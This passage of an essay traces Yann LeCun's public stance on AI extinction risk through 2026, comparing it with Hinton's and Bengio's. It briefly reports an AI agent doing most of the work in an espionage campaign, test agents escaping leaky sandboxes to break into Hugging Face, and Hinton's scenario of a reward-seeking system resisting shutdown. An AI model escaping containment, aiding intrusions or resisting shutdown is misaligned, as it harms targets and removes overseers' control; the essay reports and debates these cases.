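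The company's method is the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which LeCun developed at Meta. He explained it in *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a conversation in the journal Dædalus with James Manyika, a senior vice-president at Google's parent company. An LLM learns to predict its data in full, word by word. Predicting in full works badly for video, because nobody can predict every pixel of the next frame. A JEPA system has an encoder, which turns what the camera sees into a compressed description, and a predictor, which forecasts the next description. The two learn together, so the encoder drops whatever cannot be forecast. LeCun compared this to the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's pressure without using the position of every molecule. The known difficulty is "collapse", in which the encoder produces the same description for everything, making prediction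 trivial.

JEPA also affects safety. AMI's systems will plan "subject to safety guardrails", and a guardrail can act only on what the encoder's description contains. Training rewards the encoder for keeping predictable details, which are not always the important ones. In the earlier example of a robot with a pan of boiling water, a child's sudden lunge is the hardest thing in the kitchen to predict and also the most important. Engineers could train the encoder to keep such details, but they would first have to know which ones.

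LeCun expected early "baby" versions within a year and full systems a few years later, but he told the Financial Times there might be "an obstacle we're not seeing yet".

### An AI-run spying campaign

On 13 November 2025, six days before LeCun confirmed his departure, Anthropic published a report on what it called the first cyber-espionage campaign orchestrated by AI. It said with "high confidence" that the attackers were a Chinese state-sponsored group. *Agentic espionage*, a newsletter's summary of the report, says that the group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, against about thirty targets around the world, and that the AI did 80 to 90 per cent of the work. The AI scouted the targets, wrote the code to break in, collected passwords and extracted data, while people stepped in at only four to six critical decisions.

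US Senator Chris Murphy responded by calling for tougher regulation of AI, according to The Decoder's *LeCun accuses Anthropic of exploiting AI cyberattack fears for regulatory capture*. LeCun told him, "You're being played by people who want regulatory capture." He wrote that they were scaring everyone with "dubious studies" so that governments would regulate open-source models "out of existence", the phrase he had used before the Senate in 2023. IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Unveils AI-Driven Online Espionage Plot, But Meta's AI Expert Disagrees* (2025) adds that LeCun reposted an analysis by the commentator Arnaud Bertrand. Bertrand had asked Claude whether Anthropic's report contained any evidence that the Chinese state was responsible, and he called the report propaganda.

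Other critics had better grounds than Bertrand. One quoted in The Stack complained that Anthropic had dwelt on how its AI could help intruders and done little for the people who defend against them. Outsiders also could not check much of what Anthropic claimed. Bertrand's objection was about who the attackers were. Even if Anthropic had named the wrong country, it could still be right about how much the AI did by itself, which was what had alarmed Murphy.

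LeCun also did not explain why anyone would use this incident against open models. The spies had used a closed model, which helps his case because it shows that keeping a model on the company's own computers does not stop spies from using it. But Anthropic noticed the campaign and intervened, and a company that has released its weights can do neither. In 2023 LeCun had told TIME that people who imagined others using open models for cyberattacks were "in the business of being paranoid". When Anthropic reported a real attack two years later, he discussed the company's motives.

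This was also three and a half months after Zuckerberg announced that Meta would be more careful about openness. If LeCun had been following the company's position, he would probably have dropped the subject by then.

### Unsafe models, obedient successors

After leaving Meta, LeCun began to describe LLMs as dangerous in one respect. At Davos in January 2026 he called agents built on them "a recipe for disaster", according to Stellar Moments' *The LLM Revolution Is Over, Physical AI Is Coming* (2026). An agent is a program that uses other software to carry out a task over many steps. Podrocket's *Yann LeCun on Leaving Meta, Breaking The LLM Paradigm* summarises a podcast in which he called LLMs "intrinsically unsafe". In his view an LLM cannot foresee the results of its own actions, so it has nothing to check against a safety rule before it acts.

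He could hold this view and still deny that LLMs threaten humanity, since a system can be dangerous in use without endangering the species. In April he told an audience at Brown University that "AI sucks", and that systems which manipulate language fool people into thinking they are smart (Brown University's *In lecture at Brown, Yann LeCun discusses a new approach to AI* (2026)). When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model that worried many people because it was so good at finding weaknesses in software, he wrote, "Mythos drama = BS from self-delusion." He was replying to a security company, Aisle, which claimed that smaller and cheaper models could do much of the same analysis (Telecomlive's *Meta’s most-popular former employee and father of AI Yann LeCun*). If Aisle was right, Mythos was less special than Anthropic suggested, but the ability to find such weaknesses was also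 more widespread, so people who run the software still had reason to worry.

LeCun then took Anthropic's side in a June dispute with the US government. The government had blocked foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable, and Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic had to disable both for everyone until the government relented about two weeks later. At VivaTech, LeCun compared the block to a ban on the printing press. "Safety yes, blocking the spread of knowledge no," he said, as quoted in TechCentral.ie's *LeCun blasts Fable and Mythos bans* (2026). He took this position even though the models were closed and he had accused Anthropic of plotting against open ones. His own business may explain part of it. On the same stage, he said governments were right to want sovereignty in AI, as Maddyness reported, and a Paris laboratory with little Silicon Valley money is well placed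 to offer it.

He was at his mildest in the Dædalus conversation, where extinction did not come up. He said there was "no question in my mind" that machines would one day be as intelligent as humans in all domains. Scientists would then direct them like a staff of research assistants, and even if the assistants were cleverer, "we will still be their boss". He acknowledged that governments or companies could raise the threshold for publishing research "for geopolitical or safety reasons", but warned that secrecy would slow them down.

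LeCun had said that the way to run a research laboratory was to hire the best people, point them in a good direction and get out of their way. Manyika came close to the question of control when he asked whether people should do the same with sufficiently capable AI systems. LeCun answered that this would make sense only if the field had already found all the main ideas, and he thought it needed several more breakthroughs. He did not say whether it would be wise after those breakthroughs, though managing this way relies on the staff's good intentions.

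### The summer's escaped agents

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for download. It was one of several incidents that summer in which agents escaped their closed test environments. In an interview with Forlini (2026), *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, published in Fortune on 1 October, LeCun said he had "zero concerns" about the incidents and was not worried "at all" about AI wiping out humanity. He thought the break-ins were "totally preventable" and blamed poor oversight and design.

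LeCun said, "Those agents are doing exactly what they've been asked to do," and called the sandboxes "leaky and horribly designed". He also said that many AI labs do not understand cybersecurity. An OpenAI safety researcher said much the same that week.

LeCun was probably right that better sandboxes would have stopped the agents. But his explanation for their behavior was one Russell and Bostrom had been giving for years, and it also fits the traffic light controller. LeCun offered the agents' obedience as a reason not to worry, while Russell's concern is that machines will obey badly chosen instructions.

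The diagnosis also weakens his old argument that only very stupid engineers would build a machine able to take over, because by his own account some of the world's richest laboratories had made elementary mistakes in containing their most capable systems. As long as such accidents stay small, he could reasonably reply that they are like the early accidents that helped make aircraft safe, since nobody died and engineers can repair a sandbox.

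### Calls to slow down

In September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called for the industry to slow its race towards more powerful models or risk losing control of them. LeCun responded on 16 September at Sciences Po, a university in Paris. Alliancy's *les LLM ne mèneront pas vers une intelligence humaine* (2026) quotes him, in French, as saying that such talk was partly a way of wrapping oneself in ethics and that there was "an enormous superiority complex" behind it. He had made nearly the same charge while still at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta AI chief scientist LeCun's latest comment reveals deep industry split* reports that, when asked about Amodei on the social network Threads, he offered a "huge superiority complex" as one explanation and dishonesty or moral corruption as the other.

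He told Forlini that Amodei was "completely deluded" and, later in the interview, "crazy". He blamed effective altruism, a philanthropic movement in which many people worry about AI, and called it "super toxic". He said its followers inside the laboratories suffered from "paranoia". He also thought executives who said AI could kill everyone were running "the worst marketing campaign you can possibly imagine". That criticism fits badly with his theory of regulatory capture, that the warnings are a shrewd way to shut out competitors. He has accused Amodei of being sincere but deluded, and also of being cynical and calculating.

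He made his fullest argument against slowing down at a panel in Seoul on 12 October, which 박 (2026) covered for a Korean news site in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*. He called an AI takeover science fiction and said that, with proper safety standards, developing AI was safer than building jet aircraft. He argued that no superhuman system could suddenly appear and rule humanity, because AI improves gradually and in many fields. He had also argued that progress would be gradual in his first answers on Reddit in 2014.

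He said today's AI only replays what people already know, "except in mathematics and software development". AI research depends on both, so anyone who expects AI to speed up its own development would consider this an important concession. He also told the Seoul audience that developers can fine-tune LLMs not to give dangerous answers, though he had spent much of the year calling LLMs intrinsically unsafe because they relied on fine-tuning alone for safety.

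On 22 November he criticised Amodei again on X. "Dario's spiel since GPT-2 has always been about hyping the dangers," he wrote, referring to the model OpenAI released in 2019. He said the aim was to make open models illegal and keep Amodei in control, and compared this to the Ottoman Empire's ban on the printing press. In 2023 he had also cited the printing press when arguing against the pause. NDTV's *AI Godfather Calls Dario Amodei's Mindset 'Medieval', Questions OpenAI exit* (2026) pointed out that the history is more complicated, since a press in Aleppo was printing Arabic in 1706.

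Amodei had already denied the main charge. In July he said that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and called such models a public good when they lack dangerous capabilities. Fortune (2026) reported in August that he wanted rules that would "leave room for open-weights models" while dealing with their particular risks. When someone else blamed him for frightening the public, he replied that the problem was "a crisis of trust", because AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. LeCun has a stronger case if he means that strict enough rules would have the effect of a ban, but he wrote about motives rather than consequences.

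### The same five questions after Meta

| Question | 2023 and 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| How far off? | "A decade or two" to governments; years or centuries to Wired | Certain to come, but not next year |
| How likely is catastrophe? | Escape from control "preposterously ridiculous" | Not worried "at all"; takeover is science fiction |
| Preventable? | Yes, by hard-wired objectives | Yes, by the same design; recent incidents "totally preventable" |
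| What to do now? | Regulate products, leave research and open models free | Set safety standards, don't slow down, keep models accessible across borders |
| Those who disagree | "Naive", or seeking regulatory capture | "Deluded", "crazy", and still seeking control |

His answers on likelihood and prevention barely changed. His most notable estimate of timing came while he was still at Meta, in a talk covered by Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI*. He was optimistic that human-level AI could arrive within five to ten years, though probably not through LLMs. In 2026 he mostly said that it would come "at some point". Observer reported that at VivaTech he told the audience not to expect a "country of geniuses in a data center" the following year, using Amodei's phrase for what Amodei expects soon.

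LeCun has become harsher with interviewers. Until 2024 he was usually rude on X but patient in interviews, but in 2026 he called a rival crazy while having tea with a reporter. Meta may have been restraining him, and he no longer has a communications department to think about. Bengio moved in the opposite direction over the same period. In November he told CBS News that "we're racing towards huge dangers" (*"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*, 2026).

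### One interest for another

LeCun's departure is evidence against the simplest theory, that he dismissed extinction risk because Meta paid him to. He kept his position after he left, and he defended open models after Meta had begun to hedge on them. But AMI Labs sells an alternative to LLMs, and almost everything he said in 2026 is also good for AMI. Customers have a reason to look elsewhere if LLMs are a dead end and unsafe as agents, and investors can worry less if superintelligent machines will obey. His one new theme on risk, the danger of agents built on LLMs, is a criticism of his competitors' products.

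His opposition to a slowdown fits that interest less well. Amodei wanted to slow the most powerful models, which are LLMs, and LeCun's small company might gain if competitors using a different technology were held back. Perhaps he expected the rules to reach his own research eventually, and Nvidia, one of his investors, would sell fewer chips in a slowdown. But it is at least as likely that he believed what he said, since he had also opposed the pause proposed in 2023.

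The test is weakest on the most important question, whether AMI's systems would be hard to control, because LeCun now has the most to lose by saying that they would be. LeCun says LLMs do not plan, but AMI's systems are supposed to plan towards an objective, and the argument from instrumental convergence applies most directly to machines that do.

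## Which events hardened his position

An event could have hardened LeCun's position by changing what he believed about the danger of AI, by leading him to speak more harshly about the people who fear it, or both.

By July 2016, LeCun had stopped asking for precautions against a distant danger and held that ordinary good engineering would be enough. This was his main change of belief, and he has not moved far from that position since. His tone changed later. Before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, he mostly mocked evil machines and hypothetical bad engineers, but from the spring of 2023 he mocked people, some of them by name. The events of 2023 came too late to explain his change of belief, so they are mainly candidates for explaining his tone.

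### Events and insults on one timeline

The table sets each hostile phrase, at its earliest known use, beside what was happening at the time.

| Date | Event | Phrase |
|---|---|---|
| 2013 | LeCun joins Facebook in December | Hype has killed AI four times |
| February 2015 | Warnings by Musk and Bostrom are a few months old | People who create hype are dishonest or self-deluded |
| February 2016 | None known | "Stupid engineering mistakes" |
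| September 2019 | Argument with Russell and Bengio on Facebook | "Unbelievably stupid"; "the sex of angels" |
| February 2023 | ChatGPT is a few months old; Meta releases LLaMA on the 24th | "Criti-hype" |
| April 2023 | The pause letter is a few weeks old | "Obscurantism"; "Yuddite" |
| By early May 2023 | Hinton's resignation becomes public on 1 May | "Professional scaremongers" |
| June 2023 | The extinction statement is two weeks old | "Preposterously ridiculous" |
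| October 2023 | The Bletchley Park summit is about to open | "Fear-mongering"; "superiority complex" |
| January 2024 | None known | "Imaginary risks" |
| October 2024 | Newsom has just vetoed SB 1047 | "Complete B.S." |
| November 2025 | Anthropic reports an AI-run spying campaign; LeCun is about to leave Meta | "Dubious studies" |
| September and October 2026 | Amodei calls for a slowdown | "Completely deluded"; "crazy" |

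LeCun's mockery in 2016 came seven years before the pause letter, when Facebook had no large language model to protect and neither Hinton nor Bengio was sounding an alarm, so its cause must predate ChatGPT. He used the term "criti-hype" after ChatGPT came out but before anyone had asked for a pause. He used "obscurantism" and "Yuddite" before the public knew that Hinton had resigned, so the resignation cannot have started the quarrel.

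The table exaggerates the change in 2023, because the record from 2018 to 2021 is thin and LeCun gave many more interviews after ChatGPT's release. Speaking that much more, he would have used more new insults even if his temper had stayed the same.

### Why Hinton left Google

Hinton told Google in March 2023 that he was resigning, according to Popular Science's *'Godfather of AI' quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*, and The New York Times published his reasons on 1 May. He said he had not signed the pause letter because he did not want to criticise Google or other companies in public until he had resigned, according to AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia*.

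Hinton had thought that machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years away, or more. The latest language models, especially GPT-4, changed his mind. *The 'godfather of AI' says he's scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) reports his argument from an interview with MIT Technology Review. The human brain has about 100 trillion connections between its neurons, while the network behind ChatGPT has a trillion at most. Yet GPT-4, he said, has "hundreds of times more" knowledge than any one person. If a network with a hundredth of the connections holds a hundred times the knowledge, each connection stores ten thousand times as much. Hinton concluded that the machines may have a better learning algorithm than the brain does.

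LeCun can object to the measure because a language model reads far more text than a person could in many lifetimes. It may be fairer to compare what each learns from the same amount of experience. People do much better on that measure, as LeCun meant to show with his example of a teenager learning to drive in about twenty hours. Hinton answered that the models need their enormous training only once and can then pick up a new task from a few examples. That is a good answer for tasks with words, but it doesn't show that a language model could learn to drive.

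Hinton's other reason, which doesn't depend on language models, is that digital machines can share what they learn by copying it, while people have to explain it to one another. Bengio later put the speed of human speech at 39 bits a second. At that rate, reciting a model with a trillion connections, each stored in 16 bits, would take about 13,000 years, whereas a fast network could copy the file in under an hour. LeCun's proposed machines would have the same advantage because they would also run on digital hardware.

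Hinton was frightened partly by how people would use such machines. He did not think Vladimir Putin would hesitate to build hyper-intelligent robots to kill Ukrainians, and he suggested an international agreement like the Chemical Weapons Convention. He also expected machines to start setting their own subgoals. A system trained to maximise its reward might stop people from switching it off if staying on would bring more reward. He doubted that the companies would hold back. He had regarded Google as a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft put GPT-4 into Bing and Google rushed to compete.

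LeCun replied in MIT Technology Review that intelligent machines would bring "a new renaissance for humanity". He "completely" disagreed that they would dominate people simply because they were smarter, arguing that the most dominating humans are not the smartest. In June he told The Hub that Hinton had gone through "some sort of epiphany" two or three months before. LeCun said Hinton had thought human-level AI was 50 or 100 years away but now thought it might be 20, and so had suddenly begun to consider consequences that others had long been thinking about.

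LeCun's account of Hinton's change of mind is fairly accurate, since Hinton himself said he had "suddenly switched" his views, but it is a weak answer to Hinton's argument. LeCun denied that intelligence brings a wish to dominate, but the machine in Hinton's example resists being switched off only to get its reward. Hinton's coming late to the question does not count against him either, since Russell had been thinking about it for years and was just as worried.

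### What moved Bengio

Seven years earlier, Bengio had sounded much like LeCun. In *Will Machines Eliminate Us?* (MIT Technology Review, January 2016), he said that some people were "grossly overestimating" progress in AI, and that he used to think the field should be called artificial stupidity. He said machines did improve themselves, but very slowly and only in specialised ways. He was more worried about military uses, manipulative advertising and lost jobs than about computers taking over the world. The following month, LeCun posted his joke about the "purported AI Apocalypse". The two men held similar beliefs at that point, but only LeCun was making jokes of this kind.

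Bengio explained his change of mind later in 2023 in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, an essay on his website. In 2019 he had read Russell's book *Human Compatible* before publication and understood the argument about machines with the wrong goals. But he thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away. He also assumed it would work quite differently from existing systems, which made it hard to design safety mechanisms for it. LeCun was still making the same argument about safety design in 2023.

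When ChatGPT came out, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Over the next month or two, its unexpected mastery of language impressed him more and more. Then GPT-4 showed progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought neural networks most lacked. He suspected that OpenAI had not fundamentally changed the design and had mainly used more computing power and more or better data. He had also spent over two years on a training method of his own that might supply whatever was still missing. He revised his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90 per cent confidence.

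His concern grew over the winter and spring because other people could cheaply turn a harmless chatbot into a malicious one, or connect it to the internet as an agent that pursued goals. He had already signed the pause letter when, after reading more about AI safety, he concluded that nobody yet knew how to make an AI agent controllable. He told TIME that it was like thinking you had acted well all your life and then learning that you had been building a bomb.

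On 31 May, the day after the extinction statement came out, the press reported that Bengio felt "lost". *One of A.I.'s 3 'godfathers' says he has regrets* (Pringle, 2023) quoted him as saying so. Bengio denied having told the BBC or anyone else that he felt lost over his life's work. He said he had been describing how emotionally hard it is for someone who has built a career on doing good to wonder whether the work is dangerous. In *FAQ on Catastrophic AI Risks*, he wrote that he "would really like to be convinced that we need not worry", so he is unlikely to have adopted the fear because he found it attractive.

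LeCun took longer to understand Bengio's change of view than Hinton's. In the June interview he said Bengio was "more concerned about more immediate threats" than about machines taking over. By then Bengio had signed the extinction statement and published his essay on rogue AI.

LeCun and Bengio argued in October under a Facebook post in which LeCun called on the "silent majority" of AI scientists to speak up. VentureBeat reported that the post drew more than 150 comments. Bengio wrote that nobody yet knew how to design powerful AI systems safely, and he compared giving them away to distributing dangerous weapons. LeCun replied that a great deal of money was already going into safety, and that AI is designed to enhance human intelligence, not to do harm. But people can use a technology in ways its designers did not intend, as LeCun's own argument about the printing press assumes. Bengio accepted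 that no policy could eliminate the risk, but thought restricting access to the most powerful systems would lower it.

### The same news, opposite conclusions

LeCun, Hinton and Bengio had worked in the same field, shared a prize and signed the same letter in 2015. All three then saw ChatGPT and GPT-4 appear within months of each other, but only Hinton and Bengio came to fear extinction. The products alone therefore don't seem to explain why those two changed their minds and LeCun did not.

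LeCun said in January 2023 that ChatGPT's underlying techniques were not particularly innovative, and he saw this as a reason to play the products down. Bengio similarly thought GPT-4 had probably introduced no new design principle, but this alarmed him, because if more computing power alone could produce so much progress, less was missing than he had believed.

Their predicted dates also do not differ clearly enough to explain why one of them was losing sleep and the other was not. The "decade or two" that LeCun gave the Senate committee falls within Bengio's range of 5 to 20 years, though he gave a much wider range three months later.

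A clearer difference between Bengio and LeCun is whether they thought they knew how to control such a machine. Both had an idea for the missing ingredient. Bengio's made the danger seem nearer, while LeCun's had built-in objectives and safety limits, so the more he believed in it, the safer he thought the future would be. Before the Munk Debate, he told The Hub that the question of safe design "occupies my mind, but I have a solution. So I'm not worried." A moment earlier, he had said of the same solution that "we haven't built" it and "we don't know if it works".

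Their jobs differed too. Bengio was a university professor, Hinton had left Google, and LeCun worked for Meta, which was releasing its models. Hinton changed his mind while he worked at Google but waited until he had resigned to say everything he thought, which gives some idea of how an employer affects a scientist. If Meta had affected LeCun in the same way, he would have had a worry to reveal when he left, but he revealed none.

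### LeCun's own explanation

In 2023, TIME asked LeCun whether being right about neural networks after years of dismissal had made him surer of his other controversial opinions. He did not say yes or no, but said he had always been "somewhat opinionated and not afraid of speaking", and that he could stay silent but it was "not so much my style". He thus attributed his bluntness to temperament, which fits his mockery in 2016 better than any event does but does not explain why he was gentler in 2014 and 2017.

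In an October 2023 post to Hinton, Bengio and Russell, LeCun wrote that calling for the regulation of AI research implies that the people and organisations who do it are incompetent, reckless, self-destructive or evil, according to The Decoder's summary. On the Lex Fridman Podcast in 2024, he said that he thinks people are fundamentally good, and that "a lot of doomers are doomers because they don't think that". He seems to have taken the fear of extinction as an insult to his profession, which would explain some of the heat in his answers.

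It isn't really an insult to AI researchers to fear what they will produce when companies race one another, since someone can have that fear and still think the researchers are able and decent. Bengio included himself among those who were racing ahead. LeCun's trust in people does help explain his politics, however. He wants AI to be in many people's hands because he trusts them, and he doesn't trust a few companies to control it.

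LeCun's opinion of his opponents' honesty varies with the length of what he writes. In October 2023 he joked about one company "not lying", which implied that the others were, but he then commented that "lying" was a big word he had not used. According to another VentureBeat article, he thought that some technology leaders were "genuinely worried" but exaggerated the danger and had an "unwarranted superiority complex" that led them to trust only themselves with AI. In a post collected on Hugging Face, he wrote that he knew Demis Hassabis, at least, was sincere.

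Bengio criticised this style in his essay without naming LeCun, writing that neither certainty of doom nor "ridiculing others' views as science-fiction" is compatible with an open mind. He also recalled a 1939 disagreement between the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard. Fermi gave a nuclear chain reaction a 10 per cent chance and thought the conservative course was to play it down, while Szilard thought it was to assume the reaction would happen and take every precaution. LeCun's demand to see a design before anyone works on controls resembles Fermi's caution, which is good practice for a scientist deciding what to believe but a poor rule for deciding what to prepare for when a mistake would be irreversible.

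### How well Meta's interest fits

If Meta's interests had driven LeCun's position, he would probably have hardened it when the company first had something to lose, avoided criticising its products, and softened it when the company changed course or when he left. His tone did harden within weeks of the first LLaMA release, and his defence of open models suited Meta's strategy for the next two years.

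The other two predictions fail. In June 2023, shortly before Meta offered Llama 2 to nearly everyone, he told The Hub that language models were "intrinsically unsafe" and bet that they would disappear within five years. This is the clearest example of a remark he made about safety that could have embarrassed his employer. It also shows that he did not invent the criticism in 2026 to sell a rival technology, though it has become more convenient for him. He did not soften his position when Zuckerberg became more cautious about openness in July 2025, or after leaving Meta at the end of that year.

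LeCun's remarks are mixed on how close he was to the Meta decisions he defended. In a May 2026 podcast he said he had "zero technical influence on Llama", according to a description of the episode that the Lifeboat Foundation reproduced. But a 2023 post suggests that he knew something about how Meta made those decisions. He wrote that the "groundswell of interest" in the first LLaMA and in earlier open software had convinced Meta's leaders to release Llama 2 openly. He also told TIME that working there showed him "how sausages are made", and that the company's motives were not the ones people imagined. An insider knows more about a company's motives, but may also be less able to notice how much its views have affected his own.

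### Open research and the spread of alarm

If LeCun was driven by a fear of restrictions on research, we can predict more specifically that he would be harshest towards people who might persuade a government to restrict AI, and mild towards officials who only wanted to study it. The dates of many of his attacks fit this explanation. He told reporters in June 2023 that it would be a mistake to keep research "under lock and key", and the European Parliament approved its draft AI rules the next day, as Taylor reported. His October posts came just before the Bletchley summit. He called the supporters of SB 1047 deluded while California's legislators were considering it, and he attacked Anthropic in November 2025 when a senator cited its report as a reason for regulation.

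The milder half of the prediction also holds. When Britain set up an institute to test AI models, he welcomed it on X and wrote that AI safety was "in dire need of reliable data". He also wrote that he was "not anti-regulation". In the posts collected on Hugging Face, mostly from that autumn, he mentioned openness much more often than extinction.

He also cared about open publication for a reason unrelated to regulation. He told Manyika in 2026 that an unpublished advance is not research, "because you can fool yourself". He said he had seen ideas rise through the hierarchy of industrial laboratories and seem amazing because no outsider had tested them. Someone who believes this will see a rule against publishing as an attack on how science corrects its mistakes. He held much the same view of publishing in 2016, before any government was thinking of restricting AI.

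Proposed restrictions on research don't fully explain LeCun's position. Nobody had proposed any in February 2016, when he joked about the apocalypse, or in 2019, when he called careless designers unbelievably stupid.

The spread of alarm explains some of these cases better. An idea once confined to a few philosophers and non-profits had reached the people who run governments and companies. In the week LeCun called the idea "preposterously ridiculous", a survey of 119 chief executives at a Yale meeting found that 42 per cent thought AI could destroy humanity within five to ten years. The group was small and unrepresentative, but hardly anyone would have asked them the question a few years earlier. That autumn he wrote that the public in North America and Europe was "already scared enough". He also said he was fighting his opponents harder because their influence was growing.

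An earlier wave of alarm, set off in 2014 by Bostrom's book and Musk's remarks, may help explain LeCun's mockery in 2016, but the explanation fits only loosely. In January 2015, when the alarm was at its height, LeCun partly defended Musk and wanted ethics panels, and he didn't begin joking until a year later.

It is hard to tell whether alarm about AI or proposals to restrict it hardened LeCun's position, because alarm matters to him mainly when it leads to restrictions. The extinction statement asked for no restrictions, yet within two weeks of its release he was using his harshest language up to then. This suggests that alarm provoked him even without a demand for restrictions, though he may well have expected one to follow.

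### His colleagues, language models and hype

LeCun was already using harsh phrases before 1 May 2023, so Hinton and Bengio's change of mind does not explain why his position hardened. It did affect his argument, since he now had to explain why his friends were wrong. The friendship seems to have survived. In October he captioned a photograph of himself with Hinton and Bengio with a reminder that people can disagree and still be good friends.

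LeCun's doubts about language models help explain why he was unmoved by news that frightened his colleagues. Marcus noted in *Hinton vs LeCun vs Ng vs Tegmark vs O* that one of the two main questions in LeCun's public quarrel with Hinton, Ng and Tegmark in November 2023 was whether deep learning understands anything. But these doubts cannot explain why LeCun trusts the machines he expects to replace language models, or why he mocked the fear of AI in 2016, when nobody was afraid of language models.

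His confidence that human-level AI is difficult also rests partly on selective memory. Brown University reported that in April 2026 he expected people to be "on a good path towards human intelligence" in five years at the very best, and thought the goal was "almost certainly much harder than we think" because it always had been. Yet he told Manyika that he had been surprised at how well simple prediction works for text, and at how fast companies adopted deep learning. The field has underestimated the difficulty of some problems and overestimated that of others, including language modeling.

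LeCun resented hype from the start, so his resentment can explain a lasting disposition but not a change in a particular year. It would make him ruder when there was more hype, and there was a great deal in 2023. It would also make him as hard on optimists as on pessimists, which he has been. He told Manyika that it was "complete BS" for a team of ten people working in secret to claim it would build AGI within a few years. But Bengio complained about hype in 2016 in almost the same words and still changed his mind, so the complaint did not by itself commit anyone to LeCun's position.

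### Whether only the setting changed

The last possibility is that LeCun hardly changed, and only spoke more often and in a ruder medium. If so, he should sound the same whenever the setting is the same. He sounded patient with Le Point and the Senate committee in the same year that he was insulting people on X. His remarks about lying are even better evidence, because he made them very close together and on the same subject. He implied in a single line that his rivals were dishonest, but said that some of them were sincere when he had a paragraph to explain himself.

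But the change of medium cannot be the whole explanation. He was ruder to The Wall Street Journal in 2024 than he had been in 2017. In 2026 he called Amodei crazy in an interview, not on X. In 2023 he no longer mentioned precautions he had asked for in early 2015.

### What timing can establish

LeCun's insults began before Hinton resigned, and his mockery began before ChatGPT's release, so neither event can be the origin. Timing is much less useful for choosing among causes that arrived together. Meta released LLaMA, OpenAI released GPT-4, the pause letter appeared and Hinton resigned, all within about ten weeks in 2023. Nobody can test whether LeCun would still have written "obscurantism" that April if one of these events had not happened.

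Some later events did separate the causes. Zuckerberg's letter of July 2025 set Meta's interest apart from LeCun's belief in openness, and LeCun kept the belief. His departure removed his employer but not his views. Hinton and Bengio serve as a rough comparison group for the technical news, although they differ from him in too many other ways to be a proper control. This evidence supports a ranking of the causes of his harsher tone, from strongest to weakest:

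1. The spread of alarm to governments and the fear that it would lead to restrictions on open research. They fit most of the dated attacks from 2023 on, and LeCun gives them as his own reasons.
2. More interviews and posts, and the habits of X. They account for a good part of the apparent change, though not for the insults of 2026.
3. His old dislike of hype, which made him ready to react this way before there was much to react to.
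4. Meta's commercial interest, which probably affected what he emphasised and what he left out. It fails the tests of 2025 and 2026.
5. The turn of Hinton and Bengio, which came too late to start the quarrel and mainly changed whom he was arguing with.

LeCun's disbelief in language models and his confidence that he knows how to build a controllable machine best explain why his beliefs about AI risk did not change in 2023. His disbelief therefore does not belong on this list of what hardened his position.

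His earlier change of belief, between early 2015 and July 2016, matches no event in the timeline. By 2016 he had been answering questions about killer robots for two years, and he may have settled on the reply he found most convincing, although he did not say so in any statement from those months.
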